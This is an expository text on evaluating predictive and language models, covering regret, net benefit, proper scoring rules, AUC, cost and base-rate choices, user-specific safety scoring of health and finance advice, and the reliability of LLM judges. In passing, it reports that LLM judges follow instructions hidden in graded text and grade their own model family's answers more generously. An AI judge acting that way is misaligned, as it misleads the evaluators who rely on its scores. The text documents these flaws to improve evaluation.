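Here TPR is the share of at-risk messages that the program catches. Flag A's net benefit on the crisis line is 0.182, which is as good as catching 182 at-risk messages in every 1,000 messages with no false alarms. In the school its net benefit is −0.040, which is worse than flagging nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. Net benefit equals *p* − regret/(1 − *c*), so for any single value of *c* the option with the highest net benefit also has the lowest regret.

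A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually beside two lines for acting on everybody and acting on nobody. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that a threshold of 0.1 means accepting nine false positives for each true positive. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. Flag B fails this test on the crisis line, in spite of its 92.4% accuracy. If the counsellors simply treated every message as urgent, their regret would be 0.04, compared with 0.0578 for the flag. (This assumes that they have time to.)

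Other metrics score the probabilities directly, without fixing a threshold. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probability and what happened, counting an at-risk message as 1 and a harmless one as 0. It equals twice the regret averaged evenly over every *c* from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives an at-risk message a probability of 0.6. Services with *c* below 0.6 would flag it and have nothing to regret. The others would miss it, at a cost that falls from 0.4 to 0 as *c* rises to 1. Averaged over the whole range, the regret is 0.08, half of the squared error of 0.16. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this result, although the derivation in their appendix includes it. Millard and colleagues avoid it by making the two costs add up to 2. It makes no difference to which model ranks first.)

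Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. It also averages regret, but gives much more weight to extreme costs. The range in which a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm counts as much as the range in which it is 1 to 10 times as bad. If a model lowers its probability for an at-risk message from 0.01 to 0.001, the squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Log loss is therefore the better choice if the team fears confident mistakes about rare cases.

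The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) checked 32 performance measures for this property, and for whether each either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the cost of errors. Seventeen measures passed both tests, fourteen passed one, and only F1 failed both.

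Researchers disagree most about AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random at-risk message above a random harmless one, so only the order of the scores matters. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all their ovarian cancer model's probabilities by 100 wouldn't change its AUC, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

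In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed what AUC means in terms of regret. For a calibrated model,

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where the average runs over values of *c* that follow the distribution of the model's own scores. If most of a model's scores lie near 0.02, its AUC mainly reflects how well it would serve users for whom *c* is near 0.02. A rival model with different scores gets a different set of imaginary users. Hand objected that this lets a model determine how bad it is to miss a cancer.

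Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it only measures how well a model separates the two kinds of case. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome, and they add that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling* reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a model that reads conversations on SafeUT, a counselling platform. The model's false negative rate was 38% and its false positive rate 7%. A lower threshold would catch more people, but SafeUT can't work out from the AUROC how many extra false alarms its counsellors would get.

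### Two questions that choose the metric

Flores and colleagues reduce the choice of metric to two questions. The first is whether the team can decide each case independently or has a fixed number of places to fill. The second is whether the team knows the threshold, or the number of places, when it chooses the model.

| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of places (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit; accuracy only if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the top K |
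| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

The hiring assistant is a typical case of a quota. If the recruiter has time for 50 calls, the applicants with the 50 highest scores get them, whatever those scores are. Suppose the recruiter makes *K* calls, the pool contains *P* suitable applicants, and *T* of them get a call. The recruiter then wastes *K* − *T* calls and overlooks *P* − *T* suitable people, and the total cost is

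*c*(*K* − *T*) + (1 − *c*)(*P* − *T*) = *cK* + (1 − *c*)*P* − *T*

Only *T* depends on the model, so the best model is the one that puts the most suitable applicants among its 50, and the company doesn't have to agree on *c*. Precision (*T*/*K*) and recall (*T*/*P*) give the same ranking of the models. This simplification only makes sense if there are more than 50 people worth calling.

A deployment can also move from one column to the other. When the crisis line is quiet, counsellors can read every flagged message, and each decision is independent. On a busy night there are more flagged messages than they can read, so the order of the list starts to matter.

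### When people can only agree on a range

People rarely agree on one value of *c*, which is a reason to use the Brier score, because it covers every possible value. But those include values above 0.5, at which a false alarm would be worse than a missed suicide risk. Assel and co-authors made this criticism in 2017, and Flores and colleagues repeated the Assel team's simulation, in which 20% of patients have the condition. A highly sensitive test got a Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for declaring everybody healthy (lower is better). At a threshold of 5%, however, the sensitive test had the highest net benefit of the eight options, and declaring everybody healthy had a net benefit of zero.

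Flores and colleagues respond with a bounded Brier score. The team names the lowest and highest plausible values of *c*, called *a* and *b*, and averages regret over that interval only:

average regret = [mean of (*y* − *s*′)² − mean of (*y* − *y*′)²] / 2(*b* − *a*)

Here *y* is 1 for an at-risk message and 0 for a harmless one. The model's probability after clipping is *s*′, which means that anything below *a* becomes *a* and anything above *b* becomes *b*. The outcome after the same clipping is *y*′. (The 2 is missing from the published formula here too.)

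Suppose the crisis line's staff agree only that a miss is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, so *c* lies between 0.02 and 0.10. An at-risk message with a probability of 0.06 then adds (0.94² − 0.90²)/0.16 = 0.46 to the bounded score. Staff whose *c* is below 0.06 would act on this message, and those whose *c* is above 0.06 would miss it, with an average penalty of 0.92. An at-risk message with a probability of 0.3 or 0.9 adds nothing, because everybody in the range would act on it. The bounded score therefore ignores probability errors that wouldn't change anybody's decision.

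Limiting the Brier score to a range of decision thresholds can reverse a ranking of models. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above some threshold, which guidelines have put at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from an American screening consortium. The one they had trained with an internal threshold of 2% had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a bounded score of 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. This ranking held when they moved the bounds moderately, but not when they widened them towards the full range. A team choosing by the usual scores would have rejected the model with the lowest regret over the range where doctors disagree, although the comparison didn't test whether patients would do better.

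### How researchers choose in practice

Flores and colleagues also surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read every paper and list its metrics. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules, and fewer than 5% did at ICML.

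These counts are probably about right. A stronger model reread the relevant papers, the researchers checked a handful themselves, and the counts for accuracy and AUC held up. The researchers also argue that the metrics don't suit the decisions, since most real deployments involve independent decisions and uncertain thresholds, but the evidence for this is weaker. The stronger model's results suggested that nearly all the decisions were independent, but the researchers left decision type out of their summary because judging it took more complex reasoning. Many conference papers also compare training methods with no deployment in mind. Assuming equal error costs may be harmless in those papers, but not when a customer copies the metric.

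Researchers in medical imaging often choose a metric because others use it. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports that the organizers of a quarter of the field's competitions between 2018 and 2022 justified their metric by its popularity, and more than half gave no justification. Three competitions based their final rankings on two metrics that were mathematically identical but had different names.

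*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) was an earlier attempt from this field to choose metrics more systematically. Under its framework, researchers begin with a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of the properties that matter for the choice. It records the type of task, what the users care about, the size and shape of the objects in the image, features of the data such as rare classes or unreliable labels, and the kind of output the algorithm gives. A doctor planning radiotherapy, for example, needs the exact outline of a tumour, while a biologist tracking cells may only need their centres. If both use the same algorithm, they should score it differently.

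The researcher then follows a flowchart from the fingerprint to several complementary metrics and gets advice on applying them to the data. If confusing some classes is worse than confusing others, the framework generally recommends expected cost, which extends the idea of regret to any number of classes.

A consortium of 73 experts agreed on the framework through a Delphi process, in which specialists answer repeated rounds of questions and revise the proposals until most accept the result. The process took five workshops and nine surveys, and by the end no more than 7% of the experts opposed any part of the framework. Maier-Hein and colleagues relied on consensus because, as they acknowledge, no method can show quantitatively that one set of metrics is better than another. But consensus has limits. The framework still offers the F-score family for judging single classes, and two years later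 Van Calster, one of its co-authors, led the paper that found F1 to be the only measure with neither desirable property.

The framework has since become easier to use. Reinke and colleagues describe an online tool, shortcuts for 21 common uses, and standard code in MONAI, a software framework for medical imaging AI. They are extending it to image reconstruction, image synthesis and surgery. *Metric Hub* (2026) offers a similar workflow for choosing measures of data quality in medical AI. The original framework covers only image tasks that amount to classification, and its sister paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, does not cover predicting a continuous quantity. A fingerprint for a language model would need other entries, such as who reads the output and whether they can check it.

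### Disputed costs

Someone has to choose the value of *c*. Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, built a real system like the crisis-line flag to find urgent messages from patients to their clinicians. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one true crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20, which makes *c* 1/21, or 0.048. The survey didn't include patients.

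A well-calibrated model would therefore have needed a threshold of 0.048. The team searched its own data for the threshold with the lowest total cost, and the system ran at 0.01. The model was poorly calibrated on the test set, with a calibration slope of 0.48 (the ideal is 1). Even a carefully calculated *c* may be the wrong threshold for a poorly calibrated model.

Other groups don't agree on one number. Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians in several countries at what probability of malignancy a patient with an ovarian tumour should have advanced surgery instead of a conservative operation. The answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5.

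People who disagree about costs can still agree on a decision. Flags A and B have equal regret when

*c*/(1 − *c*) = *p*(0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − *p*)(0.20 − 0.02)

On the crisis line, Flag A is better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In the school, it is better only if a miss is more than 71 times as bad. A head teacher who thinks a miss is four times as bad and a parent who thinks it is 40 times as bad should therefore both choose Flag B. A parent who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose Flag A, and no formula can prove that judgment wrong. It is still worth calculating the threshold before debating the ratio, because the disagreement often doesn't affect the choice.

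Regret also treats costs as additive, so the hundredth false alarm of a shift counts the same as the first. Counsellors tired by false alarms may stop reading flags carefully, and the formula doesn't count the cases they then miss. Flores and colleagues also assume that acting costs the same whether or not the person is at risk, and they hold the cost of not acting on a real case fixed when they average over *c*. Flag B's regret of 0.0064 in the school is lower than Flag A's 0.0175 on the crisis line, but this doesn't mean the school is safer, because each customer measures cost on its own scale.

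### Shifting base rates

The base rate can matter more than the costs. If the school adopted the crisis line's value of *c*, it should still choose Flag B, with a regret of 0.0038 compared with 0.0104 for Flag A. If the crisis line adopted the school's value, it should still choose Flag A. With *c* = 0.05, Flag A is better only if more than about 3.7% of messages come from people at risk. A crisis line that began to attract many casual users could therefore end up with the wrong flag even if its software and its value of *c* stayed the same.

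*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains how to adjust a calibrated model to a new base rate. The method multiplies the odds in each score by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. If the supplier trained a model on the crisis line, where the odds that a message is serious are 1 to 4, and sold it to the school, where they are 1 to 99, a score of 0.5 would become about 0.04. Without the adjustment, the school would pull a child out of class for a message with a 4% chance of being serious, although its threshold is 20%.

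If the new base rate is uncertain, the team can set lower and upper bounds and average net benefit between them. Flores, Smith and colleagues space the base rates by ratios when averaging, so with bounds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. The open problems they list include formulas that become unwieldy when costs are also uncertain, and the assumption that the deployment's base rate is known, though in practice it may drift.

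The adjustment works only if crisis messages look the same in the test set as in use, and non-crisis messages do too. Cerebral's messages did not meet this condition. Crisis messages made up 32% of the test set, because the team had deliberately collected messages from the days before known crises. In October 2022 they made up 0.55% of the 102,471 messages that patients sent, and 5.4% of those that a keyword filter passed on to the model. On the test set, the model wrongly flagged 88% of non-crisis messages. With a miss counted as 20 false alarms, that was about as bad as reading every message. In use, the model wrongly flagged only 3% of the non-crisis messages that reached it.

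A change in the base rate alone can't produce that difference, because the false alarm rate is calculated only from non-crisis messages. Swaminathan and colleagues think the test set's non-crisis messages were unusually hard because many came from people close to a crisis, which would be a difference in case mix, not base rate. Their estimate that the system caught 97.5% of crises in use may be somewhat high, because they assumed a message was harmless if neither the model nor staff had flagged it. Specialists looked at crisis messages after a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the system was introduced, replies to chat messages took more than nine hours on average.

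### Outputs that are not decisions

Expected cost can handle more than two actions. A crisis service might ignore a message, send a helpline number or call an ambulance, and the team would assign a cost to each combination of action and true state. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends this measure for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores and the Matthews correlation coefficient, another common summary of right and wrong decisions. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) observes that every statistical learning course introduces expected cost but machine learning papers rarely use it. One reason may be that teams must agree on a cost for each kind of error, and three actions and three true states already produce six kinds.

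Much of a general-purpose model's output is open-ended rather than a choice from a list. A homework explanation can be correct but confusing, or wrong in a way that the pupil notices at once. Evaluators can sometimes find a decision within such output. For example, a radiology summary either tells the doctor to arrange an urgent follow-up or doesn't. The hospital can calculate regret for that decision using an error penalty that its doctors choose, but it needs another measure for the rest of the summary.

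When a classifier fails to flag a risk, the harm depends on what the rest of the system does next. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot that has a separate safety classifier. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, though the true number may be higher because they reviewed only sessions that an LLM judge had picked out. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had still given the user crisis resources during the conversation. A team that calculated regret from the classifier alone would count 80 failures, and would have to read the chatbot's answers to learn that only three of those sessions lacked crisis resources.

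## Scoring open-ended answers when safety depends on the user

Suppose a pupil asks the homework helper how to lose weight without joining a gym, and it suggests smaller portions, more walking and a weekly weigh-in. Most adults could follow this advice safely, but it might cause a girl recovering from anorexia to relapse. An evaluator who looks only at the answer can't tell these two cases apart.

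### Four ways to score free text

Evaluators can compare an answer with a reference answer that experts have approved. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, with 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions made from flashcards that German medical students use. Physicians marked five models' answers while looking at the flashcard answers. This method suits factual questions, which have the same right answer whoever asks, but it helps little when the best answer depends on the person.

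A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a language model only checks whether an answer meets them. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's developers compared the model's grading with physicians' on 60,896 examples, and the model's agreement matched or exceeded the average physician's in five of seven themes. A rubric can protect a vulnerable user if the conversation mentions the vulnerability, or if a physician thought to require a warning about it.

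Human raters can also give each answer an overall score or choose the better of two answers. If nobody tells them who is asking, they have to imagine the user and may imagine different people.

An LLM judge can score one answer, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Unless its instructions describe the user, the judge scores the answer for what *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) calls an implicit "average user".

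### The same answer for different people

Kempermann's team wanted to know how much that average hides. They define user-welfare safety as how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. Most safety testing instead looks for outputs that would be dangerous no matter who used them.

To get realistic questions, they collected 1,452 health posts and 1,248 finance posts from Reddit. OpenAI models picked out the posts that asked for advice, sorted them into eight themes, such as diet and debt management, and wrote 12 general questions for each theme. Two researchers kept six questions per theme, or 48 in all, none of which contained personal details.

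The user profiles came from people with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filled in 14 facts about each, including age, income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme, for a total of 72.

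GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without a user profile. OpenAI's o3 then judged each answer once without a profile and once with each relevant profile. It rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the safeguards, each from 1 to 7, and combined them into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

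| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

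For highly vulnerable users, scores fell from about 5 to about 3 for every model in both fields. One of these users was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. She got advice much like the homework helper's, including instructions to weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist. The advice mentioned disordered eating only in the last line.

Another case in the paper is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer tells him to put it in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues call the savings advice financially damaging because his cards charge far more interest than savings earn, but the answer's next step is to pay off high-interest debt.

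Part of the two-point drop may also come from the judge's instructions. When o3 saw a user's profile, the instructions allowed it to score answers one point lower than the other rules suggested for highly vulnerable users, and one point higher for users with strong resources. The drops for highly vulnerable users range from 1.76 to 2.18 points, so even if o3 had taken off the full point every time, a drop of 0.76 to 1.18 points would remain. Running the judge again without this rule would show how much it contributed, and would cost very little.

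The study used a single judge model, and no human experts checked its scores. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge this and are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size.

### Adding facts to the prompt

Real users often say something about themselves, which might help a model give safer advice. The second experiment tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, in five phrasings. One version ordered the facts by how relevant ten professionals per theme considered them to safe advice. The other ordered them by how likely 100 regular users of language models per theme said they would be to mention them.

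With five facts in the professionals' order, the average gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile shrank for highly vulnerable users:

| Advice and model | Gap with no facts in the prompt | Gap with five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.88 | 0.71 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 1.86 | 0.75 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.22 | 1.44 |
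| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.14 | 1.32 |

GPT-5's gap in health also ended at 1.32. The paper calls the effect of disclosure minimal, which seems too pessimistic, because disclosing five facts closed about half or more of the gap in finance and over a third in health. Scores for these users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The gap is an imperfect measure of improvement, though, because the judge without a profile also read the longer prompt. The gap could have shrunk partly because that judge lowered its score once the prompt mentioned, say, an eating disorder.

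The order of the facts made no significant difference, probably because the two lists were similar. On average, 4.5 of the top five facts were the same in health and 3.75 in finance. The order could still matter for a user who mentions only one fact. For questions about diet, professionals put health first while users put age first, so the girl in the example might have said that she was 17 without mentioning anorexia. The users' list is also based on what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they actually type.

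### Real conversations

Newer models have replaced all three in the study, but a later study of real conversations suggests that the problem remains. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 cases, the user's earlier conversations had revealed a lasting fact about them, such as a chronic condition. A language model compiled these facts into a profile, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used Kempermann and colleagues' rubric to score ChatGPT's replies with and without the profile.

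The profile raised the share of high-risk conversations (those scoring 3 or below) by 13 to 17 percentage points. In India, the share rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. Fitness advice changed the most, with its high-risk share rising from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%.

Here too, the rubric let the judge mark vulnerable users down by a point, which is enough to turn a 4 into a high-risk 3. It can't explain everything, since between 12.5% and 14.9% of conversations lost three points or more. No clinician checked the scores. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but this can't reveal dangerous replies that the judge had passed. A conversation's score was also that of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. This may partly explain why, without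 profiles, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. (It fell again with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.)

### Many profiles or richer prompts

An evaluation team can rate one answer against many user profiles, or put the user's circumstances in the prompt and rate the answer that comes back. With 48 questions and nine profiles per theme, the first design requires only 48 answers from each model, and the judge makes 432 comparisons. Each model would have to write 12,960 answers to repeat the second experiment in full, with three amounts of information, two orders and five phrasings.

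Rating one answer against many profiles shows which people a standard answer would endanger. This is useful for the homework helper, because pupils may reveal nothing about themselves. However, professionals have to spend time writing the profiles, and nine invented clients can't represent everybody who might ask. The design also penalises a model for not addressing facts it wasn't given, because the judge's top mark for safeguards requires protections that fit the particular user, and a general answer could include those only by luck.

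Prompts that include details about the user test whether a model uses those details. They suit an application that already holds this information, as a hospital's might. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) evaluates models this way, assuming they have the user's profile in advance. This approach misses people who don't disclose their circumstances, some of whom may stay silent for the same reasons they are vulnerable.

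A team that has the resources to run both designs should give the judge the full profile in each and compare the scores. If answers become safer when the prompt contains the relevant facts, the application should ask users for those facts or get them another way. If the answers don't improve, asking more questions won't help, because the model isn't using the information it already has.

Another option is to simulate a conversation, so that the chatbot can ask the user for the information it needs. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, studied VERA-MH, an open-source test in which a language model plays a user with a set level of suicide risk and a set willingness to talk about it. It is hard to make the simulated user behave as intended. Clinicians who read the conversations gave ratings of how much the user disclosed that matched the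 setting only 36.5% of the time. Their ratings of suicide risk matched in 71.6% of cases, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than planned. A chatbot could pass a conversation that was easier, or less dangerous, than the test's designers thought.

### Reliability and validity of LLM judges

All these designs depend on the judge. A judge is reliable if rerunning it, or replacing it with a similar judge, gives nearly the same scores. Reliable scores can still be invalid, for example if the raters all apply an American definition of toxic speech in Britain.

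Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that subtracts what chance would produce. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a doctor and a judge each call 90% of answers safe. They would agree on 82% even if they chose at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but allows for more raters and missing ratings. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

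Inconsistency between runs may be a smaller problem for LLM judges than flaws that are harder to notice from repeated runs. Bentley's team ran each of four judges five times on the same conversations, and each judge's results were consistent across runs, with an alpha between 0.92 and 0.98. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, reports that LLM judges favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

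Chehbouni and colleagues object to the usual practice of treating correlation with human ratings as evidence that an LLM judge's scores are valid. The ratings may be poor if the annotators had only vague criteria, as with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Even when annotators had clear instructions, researchers may give the judge different ones. SummEval's annotators rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5 while looking at several together. Researchers who later tested LLM judges on SummEval used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency or left it out.

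Agreement among several LLM judges is not good evidence that their scores are valid. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared LLM judges with three trained examiners on answers to the Thai bar exam. Three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77 among themselves, while the examiners reached 0.36. The models had mostly adopted the majority's reading of the marking rules rather than resolving the examiners' dispute, so their scores mostly left out the minority's reading.

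The most serious objection to using an LLM judge for a general-purpose model is that the judge may not apply the policy it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another treated even neutral information on sensitive topics as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. The judges were also about as accurate without the ordinary policy as with it. A school and a hospital that give the same judge different policies might therefore get much the same verdicts.

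The judges were capable of following unusual instructions, since most managed to apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. They also changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety. This rewording is easy to try, but even with it the judges changed too few verdicts.

These results seem to conflict with the two-point drop in *Safe for Whom?*, where the judge responded strongly to the profile. The difference is probably that a history of anorexia makes dieting advice more dangerous by the judge's existing standards, while the altered policies contradicted those standards. But a team shouldn't assume that every judge will use a profile. Alloula and colleagues note that, in an earlier study, common safety judges such as Llama Guard missed many unsafe cases when given a user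 profile.

### Checking judges against professionals

The main reply to these objections is to compare the judge with experts on the kind of answers it will score. Philipp's team did this with nine LLM judges and ten physicians. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the judges, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 87.8% of answers, for a kappa of 0.694. For a fair comparison, the researchers also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave a kappa of 0.709. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of only 0.612. Comparing the judge's 0.694 with that figure would have wrongly suggested that the judge was better than a physician, because a majority verdict is easier to agree with than one person's.

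The weakest judge scored 0.327, so a team can't assume that every model will judge well. Combining judges didn't help much, as the best panel of five models scored only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Philipp and colleagues also found two problems that aren't visible in the agreement figures. The first is that four of the five models that judged their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more generous to them than judges from other model families were. In *Safe for Whom?*, GPT-5 had the highest score in every column, but the judge was another OpenAI model, so this isn't good evidence that GPT-5 was safer than its rivals. The second problem is that the model judges in Philipp and colleagues' study rarely declined to give a verdict. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to easy questions and 13.7% of answers to hard ones, while Gemini 3 Flash never did.

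Studies in other fields found similar levels of agreement, with one exception that matters for safety. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three language models with three financial analysts. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on answers to eye-related questions. All agreement figures are Cohen's kappa.

| What they scored | Professionals with each other | Judge with professionals |
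|---|---|---|
| German medical answers (Philipp and colleagues) | 0.709 (one against the majority) | 0.694 (against the majority) |
| Financial reports (*FinResearchBench II*) | 0.622 | 0.694 |
| Accuracy of eye-care answers (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | 0.664 | 0.788 (senior specialist) |
| Completeness of eye-care answers (*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*) | 0.572 | 0.436 (senior specialist) |

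The judge did well on accuracy but worse than the trainee on completeness. An answer that lacks a needed warning about eating disorders is incomplete, so a judge that is good at spotting false statements could still be poor at catching answers that are unsafe for vulnerable users.

The comparison also has to use answers written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's grades were close enough to one expert's for it to stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people. On answers written by language models it failed, scoring 0 on a measure where it needed 0.5.

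Rubrics help judges considerably. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a judge's grades and an expert's rose from 0.204 to 0.627 once the judge had a structured rubric. But rubrics don't remove disagreements about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was very poor, at 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to different views of what AI should do, which more training wouldn't fix. A team in this position has to decide whose standard the judge should follow, because averaging the three experts' ratings would produce a standard that none of them holds.

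Bentley's team got much better agreement on suicide risk. Their six clinicians trained together, used a detailed 30-item form, and reached an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, using the same form, agreed with the clinicians' majority at 0.81. With GPT-4o added as a seventh rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The clinicians and the researchers all worked for Spring Health, so outside clinicians might not agree as well.

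How much agreement is enough is a matter of opinion. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. Many researchers don't report enough to apply such a rule. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no agreement figure corrected for chance.

Choosing a judge by a single agreement threshold can also mean choosing one that misses more harm. Of the four judges Bentley and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the clinicians' majority, at 0.82, but caught the smallest share of the responses that clinicians considered highly harmful, at 77.4%. GPT-5.2 caught the largest share, at 84.9%, but its agreement of 0.78 would have failed the 0.80 threshold. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but a team that cares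 most about missed harm should compare judges on that measure. The team can then use the same expert ratings to correct the chosen judge's average score for its known errors.

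## Measuring performance separately for each use and population

Even a corrected average can hide a group that a system serves badly, as the recruiter's 92% did. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for each use, domain or group of people. Every new distinction spreads the same test cases over more groups, so the number of cases needed grows quickly.

### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

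Suppose a supplier wants to sell its homework helper in several countries. Pupils use it in five ways (explanations, answer checking, essay feedback, revision quizzes and study planning) and in three languages (English, Spanish and Bengali). The supplier also divides pupils by age (younger or older) and by whether they have dyslexia, which makes four user groups. That gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 combinations, or cells. In each cell, teachers judge whether the helper's replies are correct and usable.

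The supplier should choose which groups to measure separately based on the decisions it might take. It can hold back the Bengali version or switch off essay feedback for younger pupils, so it is worth testing performance by language and age. Before looking at any results, it should write down the success rate at which it would act and how precisely it needs to know that rate. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) give similar advice to researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents.

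A team that browses the results and then tests whichever groups look bad will find problems that aren't there, because among many small groups a few always do badly by chance. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a statistical toolbox for medical imaging designed to prevent this. The user sets a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine, and the toolbox tests every group that qualifies. It compares each group with its "complementary" group, whose members differ on every attribute, so 60 groups need 60 tests rather than the 1,770 needed to compare every pair. The disadvantage is that the groups compared can differ in several ways at once. For example, younger pupils with dyslexia are compared with older pupils without it, so a difference could come from age, dyslexia or both.

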